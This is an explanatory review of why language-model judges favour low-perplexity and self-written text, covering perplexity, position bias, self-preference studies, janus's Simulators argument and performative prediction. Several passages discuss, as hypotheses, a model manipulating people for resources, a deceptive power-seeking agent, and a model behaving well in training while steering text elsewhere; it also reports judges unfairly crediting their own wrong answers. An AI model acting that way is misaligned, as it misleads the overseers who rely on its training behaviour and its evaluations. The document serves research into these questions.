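# Preferences for low-perplexity and self-generated text in language models

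## What does it mean for a language model to prefer a text?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first trained the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to predict how a text continues, then turned them into assistants. Many people now also use such models as judges to score answers, rank chatbots or choose between summaries, and developers use some of the verdicts in further training. These judges often favour passages they can easily predict, and some favour passages they wrote themselves. Researchers tend to call both habits preferences, but the word can mean several different things.

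### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model's vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", and progressively smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

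Next-token prediction means training the model to put high probability on the token that comes next. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes explainers on machine learning, a chunk of five tokens yields four exercises, because the model must predict each token after the first from the ones before it. The penalty at each position is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. This is 0.693 for a probability of 0.5, 4.605 for a probability of 0.01, and zero for a probability of 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this over a huge body of text. Raschka points out that nothing in the procedure marks a continuation as true or helpful.

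The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this first stage pre-training and its product a base model. The stage takes weeks or months. A base model continues text, so if someone types an instruction, it may well produce more text of the same sort instead of following it. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, mostly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates chosen examples of instructions and good replies. Barolo notes that this uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, on different text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies and is rewarded for those that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, and penalised for the rest.

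Both methods change the model's probabilities, so the probability an assistant gives to a sentence no longer simply estimates how often such a sentence appears in human writing. Judges are usually assistants, because a judge has to follow the instruction to judge. A bias in judging could therefore come from either stage of training.

### Perplexity

Log loss measures one token at a time. Perplexity gives a figure for a whole passage: it is the exponential of the average log loss. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, has the standard formula, here for a passage of $N$ tokens:

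$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The term $p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gives to token number $i$ after the tokens before it.

Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The log losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, and the perplexity is the exponential of that average, which is 4. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the passage a probability of 1. A false statement can also have low perplexity, because a model can assign high probabilities to its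 tokens.

The likelihood of the same passage is the probability the model assigns to the whole passage, which is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125, or 1 in 64. A passage twice as long with equally predictable tokens would have a likelihood of 1 in 4,096 but still a perplexity of 4. For this reason, researchers mostly use perplexity to compare texts of different lengths.

Perplexity depends on both the model and the text. Another model might give each of those three tokens a probability of 0.1, and the passage would then have a perplexity of 10 for that model. Perplexity also depends on the preceding context, since an answer is easier to predict after the question it answers. Comparing raw figures across models is also risky because, as Hugging Face notes, two models may split the same passage into different tokens, so their averages are taken over different units.

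A model's own output usually has low perplexity for it, because the model wrote the text by sampling tokens from its own probabilities, and common settings favour the likeliest tokens even more. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) found that every judge model whose probabilities they could obtain had lower average perplexity on its own replies than on other models' replies. Human writing generally has higher perplexity for a model than the model's own output, according to *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026).

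Text written by one model can also have low perplexity for another. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three recent systems rewrite personal narratives, then measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that had no part in the rewriting. The human originals averaged 22.8. The rewrites averaged 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet, and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose drop was under 5%. So a passage may have low perplexity for a model acting as judge because that model wrote it, because another model did, or because a person wrote it in a very ordinary style. Experiments need careful design to distinguish these causes.

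### How a model judges a text

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). The two most common formats are single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one text, and pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two texts or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison reveals small differences that separate scores can miss, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared.

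The verdict is itself a token, and this lets researchers measure more than a bare choice. If the prompt labels the two texts A and B, the judge has some probability of answering "A" and some probability of answering "B". Wataoka and colleagues turn these into a score:

$$\text{score}_A = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

A judge that assigns a probability of 0.6 to "A" and 0.2 to "B", with the rest spread over other tokens, gives text A a score of 0.75. For single texts, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) asked the judge for a rating from one to five and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "4" and "5" gives the text a score of 4.5.

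This score is different from the likelihood of the text, although both come from next-token probabilities. The likelihood of text A is the probability of the words in text A, while the score for text A depends on the probability of a single letter after a prompt that contains both texts.

Pairwise verdicts are known to depend on the order of the texts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two answers. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in fewer than 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. This was a hard test because the two answers were nearly alike, but reversals were still common when Panickssery and colleagues compared summaries from different sources. GPT-4 reversed its verdict 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

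Later judges have the problem too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the two texts led to inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% with Llama3-8B. The direction and strength of the bias also vary, so no fixed correction would suit all of these models. Zheng and colleagues' judges mostly favoured the first text, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second. Of the 908 pairs where the order affected its answers, it chose whichever text came second both times in 794 and whichever came first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and a much weaker bias.

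Researchers therefore show each pair in both orders. Panickssery and colleagues and Wataoka and colleagues average the two scores. If a judge always gives 0.9 to the first text, each text gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, for a neutral average of 0.5. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any other result is a tie. Averaging keeps more information, but an average near 0.5 can come either from a judge that rates the texts equally or from one that responds almost wholly to position. With a judge like Llama 2, whose choices flipped 89% of the time, an average slightly above 0.5 reflects small differences in confidence more than a consistent choice.

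### Likelihood, verdicts and outcomes

When linguists say that a model prefers one sentence to another, they often mean only that it gives the first a higher probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) describes two ways to test which word a model favors after "The keys to the cabinet". One is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is" as the next word. The other is to put the fragment inside a question and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The two methods would give matching results if the model had perfect access to its own probabilities. For the six models tested, the results did not match, and the gap generally widened as the question moved further from plain word prediction.

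Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, took this further with 21 open models and about a thousand pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference first as the difference in log probability between the two sentences, then by prompting the model for a judgment, with forced choices averaged over both orders. Models preferred the grammatical sentence well above chance on both measures, but the measures agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The sentences in each pair were almost identical, and the models judged only their grammar. Judgments about the quality of two long answers might follow likelihood more or less closely than this, but we can't simply assume that a model will call the text it finds likelier better.

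Wataoka and colleagues think that perplexity affects how language models judge quality. In their account, model judges favour their own text because it is familiar, meaning that it has low perplexity for them, and they would favour equally familiar text by anyone else.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above output of equal quality from another source, and self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from text by others. Panickssery and colleagues say that they use "self" in a prosaic sense. If GPT-4 writes a summary under one prompt and grades it under another, the summary counts as "its own" because the same underlying model did both. Using the word this way doesn't imply that GPT-4 has a concept of itself. A model could also show self-preference without self-recognition, just as a cook in a blind tasting might pick his own soup because it has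 the amount of salt he likes, without knowing that he made it.

Philosophers and economists use "preference" in a sense that doesn't quite match either a likelihood or a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation of two things, typically states of the world. For example, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on what she plans to do with the material. In the same spirit, an outcome preference is a disposition to choose actions because of the state of the world they bring about.

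The "because" is the hard part to establish. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects and it had a chance to learn this. A mouse that runs right, where the cheese usually is, will run left once it learns that the cheese has moved. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a designed plug would, but it would not change shape for a wider pipe. The test is harder to apply to trained AI systems. Many would adapt only if someone retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues often count the training process as part of the agent. With a language model, an experimenter can at least describe the change in the prompt.

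Applied to a judge, the test might run like this. The judge picks text A. The experimenter then explains that the winning text will be deleted instead of published, and asks again. If the verdict stays put, it was a report on the text and carries no information about what the judge would bring about. (It would not show that the model lacks outcome preferences, either, since the instruction was to assess quality.)

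Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use a looser standard. They count any stable disposition to choose as a preference and leave questions of consciousness aside, but they require the choice to have a consequence. Their 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked, such as alphabetizing either a short list or one twice as long. The choice therefore determined what the model did next, which a verdict alone would not do. A model could still pick a task because the description sounds familiar, regardless of the work involved.

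Two questions remain. The first is whether high likelihood leads a judge to a favourable verdict. The second is whether high likelihood or a favourable verdict is evidence that a model would act to bring about some state of the world, such as one with more predictable text in it. A yes to the first would leave the second open. Next-token prediction scores a model on text that already exists, and on the face of it the model's predictions cannot change that text.

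## Does training on prediction reward a model for making text predictable?

A language model in pre-training cannot improve its score by choosing text that is easier to predict, because the training text is already fixed. The pseudonymous AI researcher janus built a well-known argument on this point in the 2022 essay *Simulators*.

janus was responding to people who describe GPT models as agents that care only about predicting text, or about playing roles accurately. Such an agent would have reasons to want easier text. Given the opportunity, it might write more predictable text itself or arrange to receive easier prompts. janus thought this behaviour would be very unexpected in GPT, because of how pre-training works. After each prediction, the token that is actually in the text joins the context for the next one, whatever the model guessed. Nobody samples text from the model at this stage,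 so its guesses have no later effects for training to reward.

One reader objected that a model might accept a higher loss on one token if that made the next one easier to predict, and that a very capable model might even manipulate people into giving it resources for better predictions. janus replied that the predicted tokens have no influence on the text the model must predict later, so training does not reward it for favouring a token because of its effects. For the same reason, training gives a model no direct incentive to avoid habits that do harm only when it writes, such as getting stuck in a loop. Pre-training did not reward the model for producing loops either, even though looping text is extremely predictable.

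The essay also sets out what janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, at any level of competence up to the model's own limit. The name adapts an older claim in AI safety, that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. A model continuing a story about an ambitious villain may write his clever plans and then his downfall, since stories often go that way, but it does not share his aims. By the same logic, a model could write convincing lines for a character who loves clichés and hates surprises without itself having a preference for predictable text.

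### A worked example

Suppose every training text has two tokens. Half of the texts start with A, which is always followed by the same token. The other half start with B, which is followed by one of 16 equally likely tokens. Measured in bits (using logarithms to base 2), the log loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 4 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/16.

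A model that has learned these frequencies gives A and B a probability of 50% each, so its loss on the first token is 1 bit. Its loss on the second token is 0 bits after A and 4 bits after B, which averages to 2 bits and brings the average total to 3 bits.

Now suppose the model leans towards the easy texts and gives A a probability of 90%. Its first-token loss falls to 0.15 bits on texts that start with A but rises to 3.32 bits on texts that start with B, and the average goes up from 1 to about 1.74. The second token still costs 2 bits on average, because half of the texts still start with B. If $a$ is the probability the model gives to A, the total loss is

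$$L_{\text{fixed}}(a) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 a - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-a) + 2$$

This is lowest at $a = 0.5$. The last term does not contain $a$, so the model cannot make the second token easier to predict by changing its prediction for the first.

The calculation comes out differently if the developer measures loss on text the model writes itself. The model's own choices then determine how often B appears, and the loss becomes

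$$L_{\text{own}}(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a) + 4(1-a)$$

A model that always writes A, followed by its fixed partner, has a loss of zero.

| Probability of A | Loss on fixed text (bits) | Loss on the model's own text (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 3.74 | 0.87 |
| 99% | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 |

Some image generators train under conditions closer to the right-hand column. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first learns only from how well its own images pass as real. janus mentions one such network that always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator controlled which images were judged, so it could do better by leaving hands out. A language model in pre-training can't leave out hard words, because it doesn't choose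 the text it is scored on.

A developer could let the model write its own text and still get an even split, with the right scoring. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of text $x$ in the data and $q(x)$ the probability that the model writes it. Rewarding the model with $\log_2 p(x)$ alone would favour A, since the A text earns −1 and each of the 16 B texts earns −5. The developer can correct for this by subtracting $\log_2 q(x)$, a penalty for concentrating on a few texts:

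$$\text{average score} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log_2 p(x) - \log_2 q(x)\right]$$

This average is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average reaches its maximum of zero when the model writes each text as often as it occurs in the data, which means starting half of its texts with A. If the model starts 90% of them with A, the average is −0.53.

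The best split between A and B depends on the form of the penalty. If the developer keeps the full reward for likelihood and subtracts the KL divergence as a separate penalty with weight $\beta$, the best ratio of A texts to B texts is $2^{4/\beta}$ to 1. The model should then write A 94% of the time with a weight of 1, and 57% of the time with a weight of 10. The split approaches 50/50 only as the weight becomes very large.

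### Forward-looking activations

The fixed-text argument applies to the tokens a model predicts, but not to its activations, the internal numbers it computes to make each prediction. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can use activations from earlier positions in the text when computing later ones. Earlier activations can therefore improve later predictions, and training adjusts how the model computes them accordingly.

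janus discusses this in a follow-up essay, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), where "myopic" means short-sighted. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving facts about the tower, including its location, although the next word is probably just "is". According to the essay, a model can give up some accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. But pre-training on human text is still "consequence-blind", in janus's phrase, because nothing the model outputs can alter the text.

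Caspar Oesterheld illustrated the difference in a comment on janus's follow-up. In his example, a model receives the number 10 and must predict the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. The component that makes the second prediction is too small to work out Fibonacci numbers by itself. A first output of 55.0000000000034 would help, because its last digits give the ninth number, 34, which can be added to 55 to get 89. Training on fixed text will not produce this output, because the second component receives the true 55 from the data, without the extra digits. The extra digits would also make the first prediction less accurate. Training can, however, improve the internal representation that both components share, even if this makes the first prediction somewhat less accurate.

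In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared two explanations for why activations often contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the network computes something that is useless for the present token but will help with later ones. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the present token also happens to help with later ones. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position could not adjust the computations at earlier positions. Later positions could still read the earlier activations, but training no longer shaped those activations to help them.

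The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model receives a stream of random numbers and must sometimes output the sum of the sines of the previous ten. Computing each sine when its number arrives is much easier than computing all ten at once. In one version of the task, an ordinary model reached a loss of 0.003 and a myopic one reached 1.03. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26.

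The gap was far smaller on ordinary English. The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 had a log loss of 3.28 per token after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, or perplexities of about 27 and 30. A model that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of context in this small model came from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues also trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that pre-caching mattered more as the models grew. janus reports the same trend from informal experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures.

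The kind of text matters as well. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before it starts writing contains about each token it will write. For strings generated from a formal grammar, this information was mostly about the next few tokens. For a path-finding task, the computation also contained a good deal of information about later tokens.

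Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied how models learn to represent information that seems useless for predicting the next token. One of their models, trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, also learned to represent squares that made no difference to which moves were legal next. The training signal from later moves helped to produce these representations, while the signal from the immediate next move had no clear effect on them. Parameter sharing also contributed, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns because it is useful at one position also happens at others.

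This preparation is compatible with the fixed-text argument. In the two-token example, a network with too little capacity might predict the first token slightly less accurately because it uses some of that capacity to prepare for the second. But training would not push its errors towards A, since B would still appear half the time.

### When the text depends on the model

The argument holds only if the training text is independent of the model. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that this is becoming less true, because people publish text written by language models and developers then train new models on it.

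In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem of predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. They call such predictions performative. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their main illustration is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature $X$ of each flip is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \theta X$, and the true probability of heads is

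$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias the coin would have without the prediction's influence, $\varepsilon$ is the strength of that influence, and $\theta$ is the number the model learns. Suppose $\mu = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and $X$ is +1. A model trained before anyone uses its predictions will predict heads with probability 0.7. Once people use it, the true probability rises to 0.74. If the developers retrain it on the new flips, it predicts 0.74 and the true probability rises to 0.748. With further retraining, both approach 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues call this point, where $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, performatively stable.

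But the loss is lowest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, not at the stable prediction. There, the predicted probability of heads is 0.83 and the true probability is 0.77. The average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. The prediction is less accurate, but it pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes the coin easier to predict. Predictions cannot steer the outcome this way when the text is fixed.

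Retraining alone does not lead to the lowest-loss point, because each round treats the latest data as fixed and ignores the model's influence on the next batch. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) had to add a term to the retraining objective to reach that point. Retraining may also never settle on a stable model. The guarantees that it will, in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), require the data to respond only weakly to the model and the loss to have a simple bowl-like shape, which the loss of a large neural network does not have.

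The two-token example gives a similar result. Suppose half of each new batch of texts comes from people, who still start with A half the time, and half comes from the model. If the model starts with A 90% of the time, 70% of the next batch starts with A. A model retrained on that batch starts with A 70% of the time, the next one 60%, and the share keeps falling towards 50%. Steering the text towards A would lower the loss, which is smallest on the mixed text when the model starts with A about 91% of the time, assuming that its second-token predictions stay the same, but ordinary retraining does not move the model towards that share.

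If all the text came from the model, the share of A would stay the same on average, whatever it was to begin with. Chance could shift the share from one round to the next, but on average no more towards A than towards B.

Other training procedures do teach models to improve their performance by changing their own inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They say an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would still not learn that behaviour with ample capacity and training.

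One of their tests asks a learner to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The learner can thus accept a larger error now for a smaller one later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, the method behind language-model pre-training, almost never did this. Learners often did it under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happens to make its later targets easier to predict scores well and gets copied, even though no single update was meant to produce that behavior.

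In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommendations more accurate than ordinary training did, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. In their simple tests, Krueger and colleagues largely removed the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This did not work in the news simulation.

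For language models, the comparable risk would come from how developers choose between systems. If developers kept whichever model had the lowest loss on recent web text, and each candidate had already shaped part of that text, they could favour a model that had made its part more predictable. A shared test set that predates all the candidates would remove this advantage.

### Reinforcement learning on whole outputs

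Reinforcement learning doesn't use a fixed text. The model writes complete answers, and a grader scores them. Training makes every token in a high-scoring answer more likely, so an early token can get credit for what it leads to. In the two-token example, if texts that start with A score better on average, the model learns to start with A.

Reinforcement learning does reward a model for steering its text towards whatever the grader scores highly. Predictable answers earn more reward only if the grader scores them higher or the reward includes likelihood directly. The biases of model judges therefore matter wherever developers use those judges' scores as rewards.

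Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. In a comment on *Simulators*, janus noted that the penalty weights were very small in practice, such as 0.001 in one Anthropic paper. Under the formula above, a reward for likelihood with a penalty that weak would reduce the probability of the B texts to almost zero if training reached its optimum. janus added that developers stop long before then.

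It is unclear how much of the original predictor survives reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call it plausible but uncertain that this training only selects which kind of text the model predicts, much as a prompt does. The alternative is that the training turns the predictor into an agent that pursues high reward.

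### Objections to the argument

Several critics object to describing a language model as a simulator. *Simulators* compares a model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that evolve under those laws. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* argues that a model does not run one particular simulation. Given a news report that begins with the politician John McCain bartending at a seedy nightclub, a model may assign a fairly high probability to the satirical newspaper *The Onion* as the source while the author and date remain uncertain. Its prediction covers all these possibilities at once. In the discussion of another critique, *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs*, a reader defended the frame as an improvement on more confused ways of thinking about language models.

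This dispute doesn't affect the fixed-text argument, which depends only on where the training text comes from. The second problem in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* is more serious for conclusions about how a model writes. A model can predict very well and still write text unlike anything in its training data. Suppose someone alters a model to give a 1% probability, at every position, to a new token that never appears in the data. The log loss on real text rises by only about 0.01 per token, but when the model writes 1,000 tokens, the new one is almost certain to appear. After that, the model could write anything, including the most predictable text possible, without changing its loss on real text, which never contains the new token.

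The example shows that a good score on fixed text does little to constrain how a model behaves once it can tell that it is writing, though nobody expects pre-training to produce the exact behaviour in the example. In the comments on *Simulators*, janus agreed that training incentives do not strictly determine what a network computes and that a model could come to care about the effects of its outputs anyway, but knew of no convincing argument that it would.

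Hubinger and colleagues include short-sightedness in their definition of a predictive model. Such a model picks each output as the best available prediction and never makes an early prediction worse to make later ones easier. They endorse the prediction orthogonality thesis and spend much of the work on what people could safely do with such a model. They later say that, until that point, the idea that real language models fit this description "was just an assumption".

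They list nine things a language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictor of the world and a deceptive agent seeking power. Another is an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, and so might accept some bad predictions to make later ones easier. If it did this on training text, it would score worse, as the model that guessed A at 90% did, and training would correct it. It could avoid correction only by making its best predictions in training and steering text towards predictability elsewhere.

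*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that pre-training is unlikely to produce an agent with hidden long-term aims. Prediction is a simple goal to represent for a network that already models the world well, so a different goal would not be much simpler. Pre-training does not directly reward caring about the future, so that concern would have to develop as an extra step. A model also gains comparatively little in pre-training from understanding its own situation, which it would need to do in order to behave differently outside training.

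Jacob Pfau questioned the last of these in a comment, arguing that knowledge of its own situation becomes more useful to a model as developers clean their training data more strictly. Evan Hubinger replied that such knowledge does help in pre-training, but less than in settings such as reinforcement learning, where the model acts directly in the world. The authors also raise a difficulty for their own view. To predict what people write, a model has to predict long-term planning, so it probably contains machinery capable of such planning. Later training could lead the model to use that machinery to choose its own outputs, which the authors think is especially likely with reinforcement learning.

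## How far do models overrate their own text once quality is accounted for?

A model that writes better answers than its rivals is right to prefer its own. If GPT-4 chooses its own summary over a much weaker model's nine times out of ten, the cause could be bias, good judgment or both. The raw rate at which a judge chooses its own text doesn't show how much each contributes.

Raw scores can also suggest that a model underrates its own text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores that ten recent judges gave to their own output and to other models' output. GPT-5.5 gave its own output 5.78 and the others' 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and the others' 4.35. Both gaps were far too large to be chance, but GPT-5.5 may have written better than average and Grok 4.3 worse. The study reports that apparent self-preference disappeared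 when controls were applied.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the problem into a formula. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in quality between the judge's own answer and its rival's, and let $b$ be the judge's bias towards its own answer. The probability that the judge picks its own is then

$$P = \sigma(\delta + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If two answers are equally good and a judge has a bias of 0.5 toward its own, it picks its own 62% of the time. An unbiased judge would do the same if its answer were better by 0.5, so their votes alone are not enough to distinguish the two judges.

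Under this formula, the same judge can look more or less biased depending on which models' answers it compares with its own. A bias of 0.5 raises the rate at which it picks its own answer by 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when its own answer is better by 3.

### Tasks with checkable answers

One way to account for quality is to use questions with known answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and programming tasks with automatic tests. Eleven judge models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponent models. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, without the models' names.

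The researchers call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful if the reverse is true. Models that did better on a task voted for themselves more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 on each of the three tasks. They were also more accurate judges. When exactly one answer to a maths question was right, 97.3% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were legitimate, compared with 51.8% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

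A strong model can have a high legitimate share without judging fairly. If its text is better than a weak opponent's in 95 of 100 comparisons, and it votes for its own text every time regardless of quality, 95% of its votes will be legitimate.

Comparisons in which only the opponent's answer was right are more informative. In these, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own maths answer 86.2% of the time, although it chose its own answer in only 55.2% of all comparisons. On MMLU, it chose its own wrong answer 73.5% of the time. Larger models generally made this error at higher rates on both tasks, though they gave fewer wrong answers.

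The 86.2% average weights the seven opponents equally. The rate was 100% against five of them, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. A strong model rarely fails a problem that a weak one solves, so each 100% figure probably rests on a handful of cases.

Letting the judge reason before its verdict lowered the harmful rate on maths, for example from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. This is consistent with the judge making the same mistake when checking a problem as when answering it, which would lead it to favour that wrong answer whoever had written it.

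### Outside judges as the standard

Models mostly judge essays, advice and summaries, which have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues compare each judge with a panel of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge) is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. A positive score means the judge rates its own answers higher than the panel does.

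The choice of standard can change whether a model appears to overrate itself. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. This is higher than the 50% Llama gave it, which suggests that Qwen overrates itself, but lower than the panel's 54.5%, which makes Qwen's DBG score slightly negative.

The panel's verdicts only approximate true quality. On 100 instructions, it agreed with human annotators about which answer was better 74% of the time. The errors mostly cancelled out in the totals, since the panel gave one of the two models a 66% win rate and the humans gave it 63%. But if the panel consistently disliked a style that people like, the errors would not cancel, and a judge that shared the human taste would seem biased.

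On this measure, small models appeared far more biased than large ones. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B a score of 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models follow instructions better and judge more fairly. However, a judge that chose at random would pick its own text half the time. If that text deserved to win only 8% of the time, the judge's DBG score would be 42 points even with no preference for its own text.

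### Comparison with another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They begin by splitting the bias into two parts. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons the judge deserves to win. Let $s_1$ be the average probability with which it votes for itself when it deserves to win, and $s_0$ the same probability when it deserves to lose. Bias is the judge's average vote for itself minus the share it deserves, which works out as

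$$\text{bias} = \underbrace{(1-a)\,s_0}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{a\,(1-s_1)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Suppose a model compares its own text with a competing text on 100 items, and its own is better on 60. It votes for its own text with probability 0.9 when that text is better and 0.45 when it is not. On average, it wrongly votes for its own text on 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 of all items and wrongly votes against it on 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The bias is the difference, 0.12.

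The two parts can cancel out. If the same judge voted for itself with probability 0.7 when its answer deserved to win, its unrecognised merit would also be 0.18 and its bias would be zero, even though it would still give its losing answers far too much credit. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on the losing answers.

The 0.45 needs a baseline, because a judge that finds a question hard will often vote wrongly no matter who wrote the answers. For each item where the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, the researchers found another model whose answer had also lost to that opponent's. The judge then compared this substitute answer with the opponent's. If it votes for the substitute with probability 0.40, only 0.05 of the 0.45 is specific to its own text. Since the judge's answer lost on 40 of the 100 items, that difference amounts to about two votes in the whole set.

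Roytburg and colleagues call this control the evaluator quality baseline. They applied it to 16 models and nine datasets when they reran four earlier studies, including both Chen studies and the summary experiments by Panickssery and colleagues. Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

That figure is an average over judges and datasets, and negative results pull it down. The main results cover 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The judge gave its own losing answers significantly more credit than the substitutes in 28 of them, and the same credit or less in 21. For some judges, much of the original effect remained. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to an assistant, Gemma-2-9B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 43.5%, 22.9 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes.

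The results for the multiple-choice questions in MMLU show how much judges differ:

| Judge | Losing answers tested | Vote for own losing answer (%) | Excess over control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173 | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
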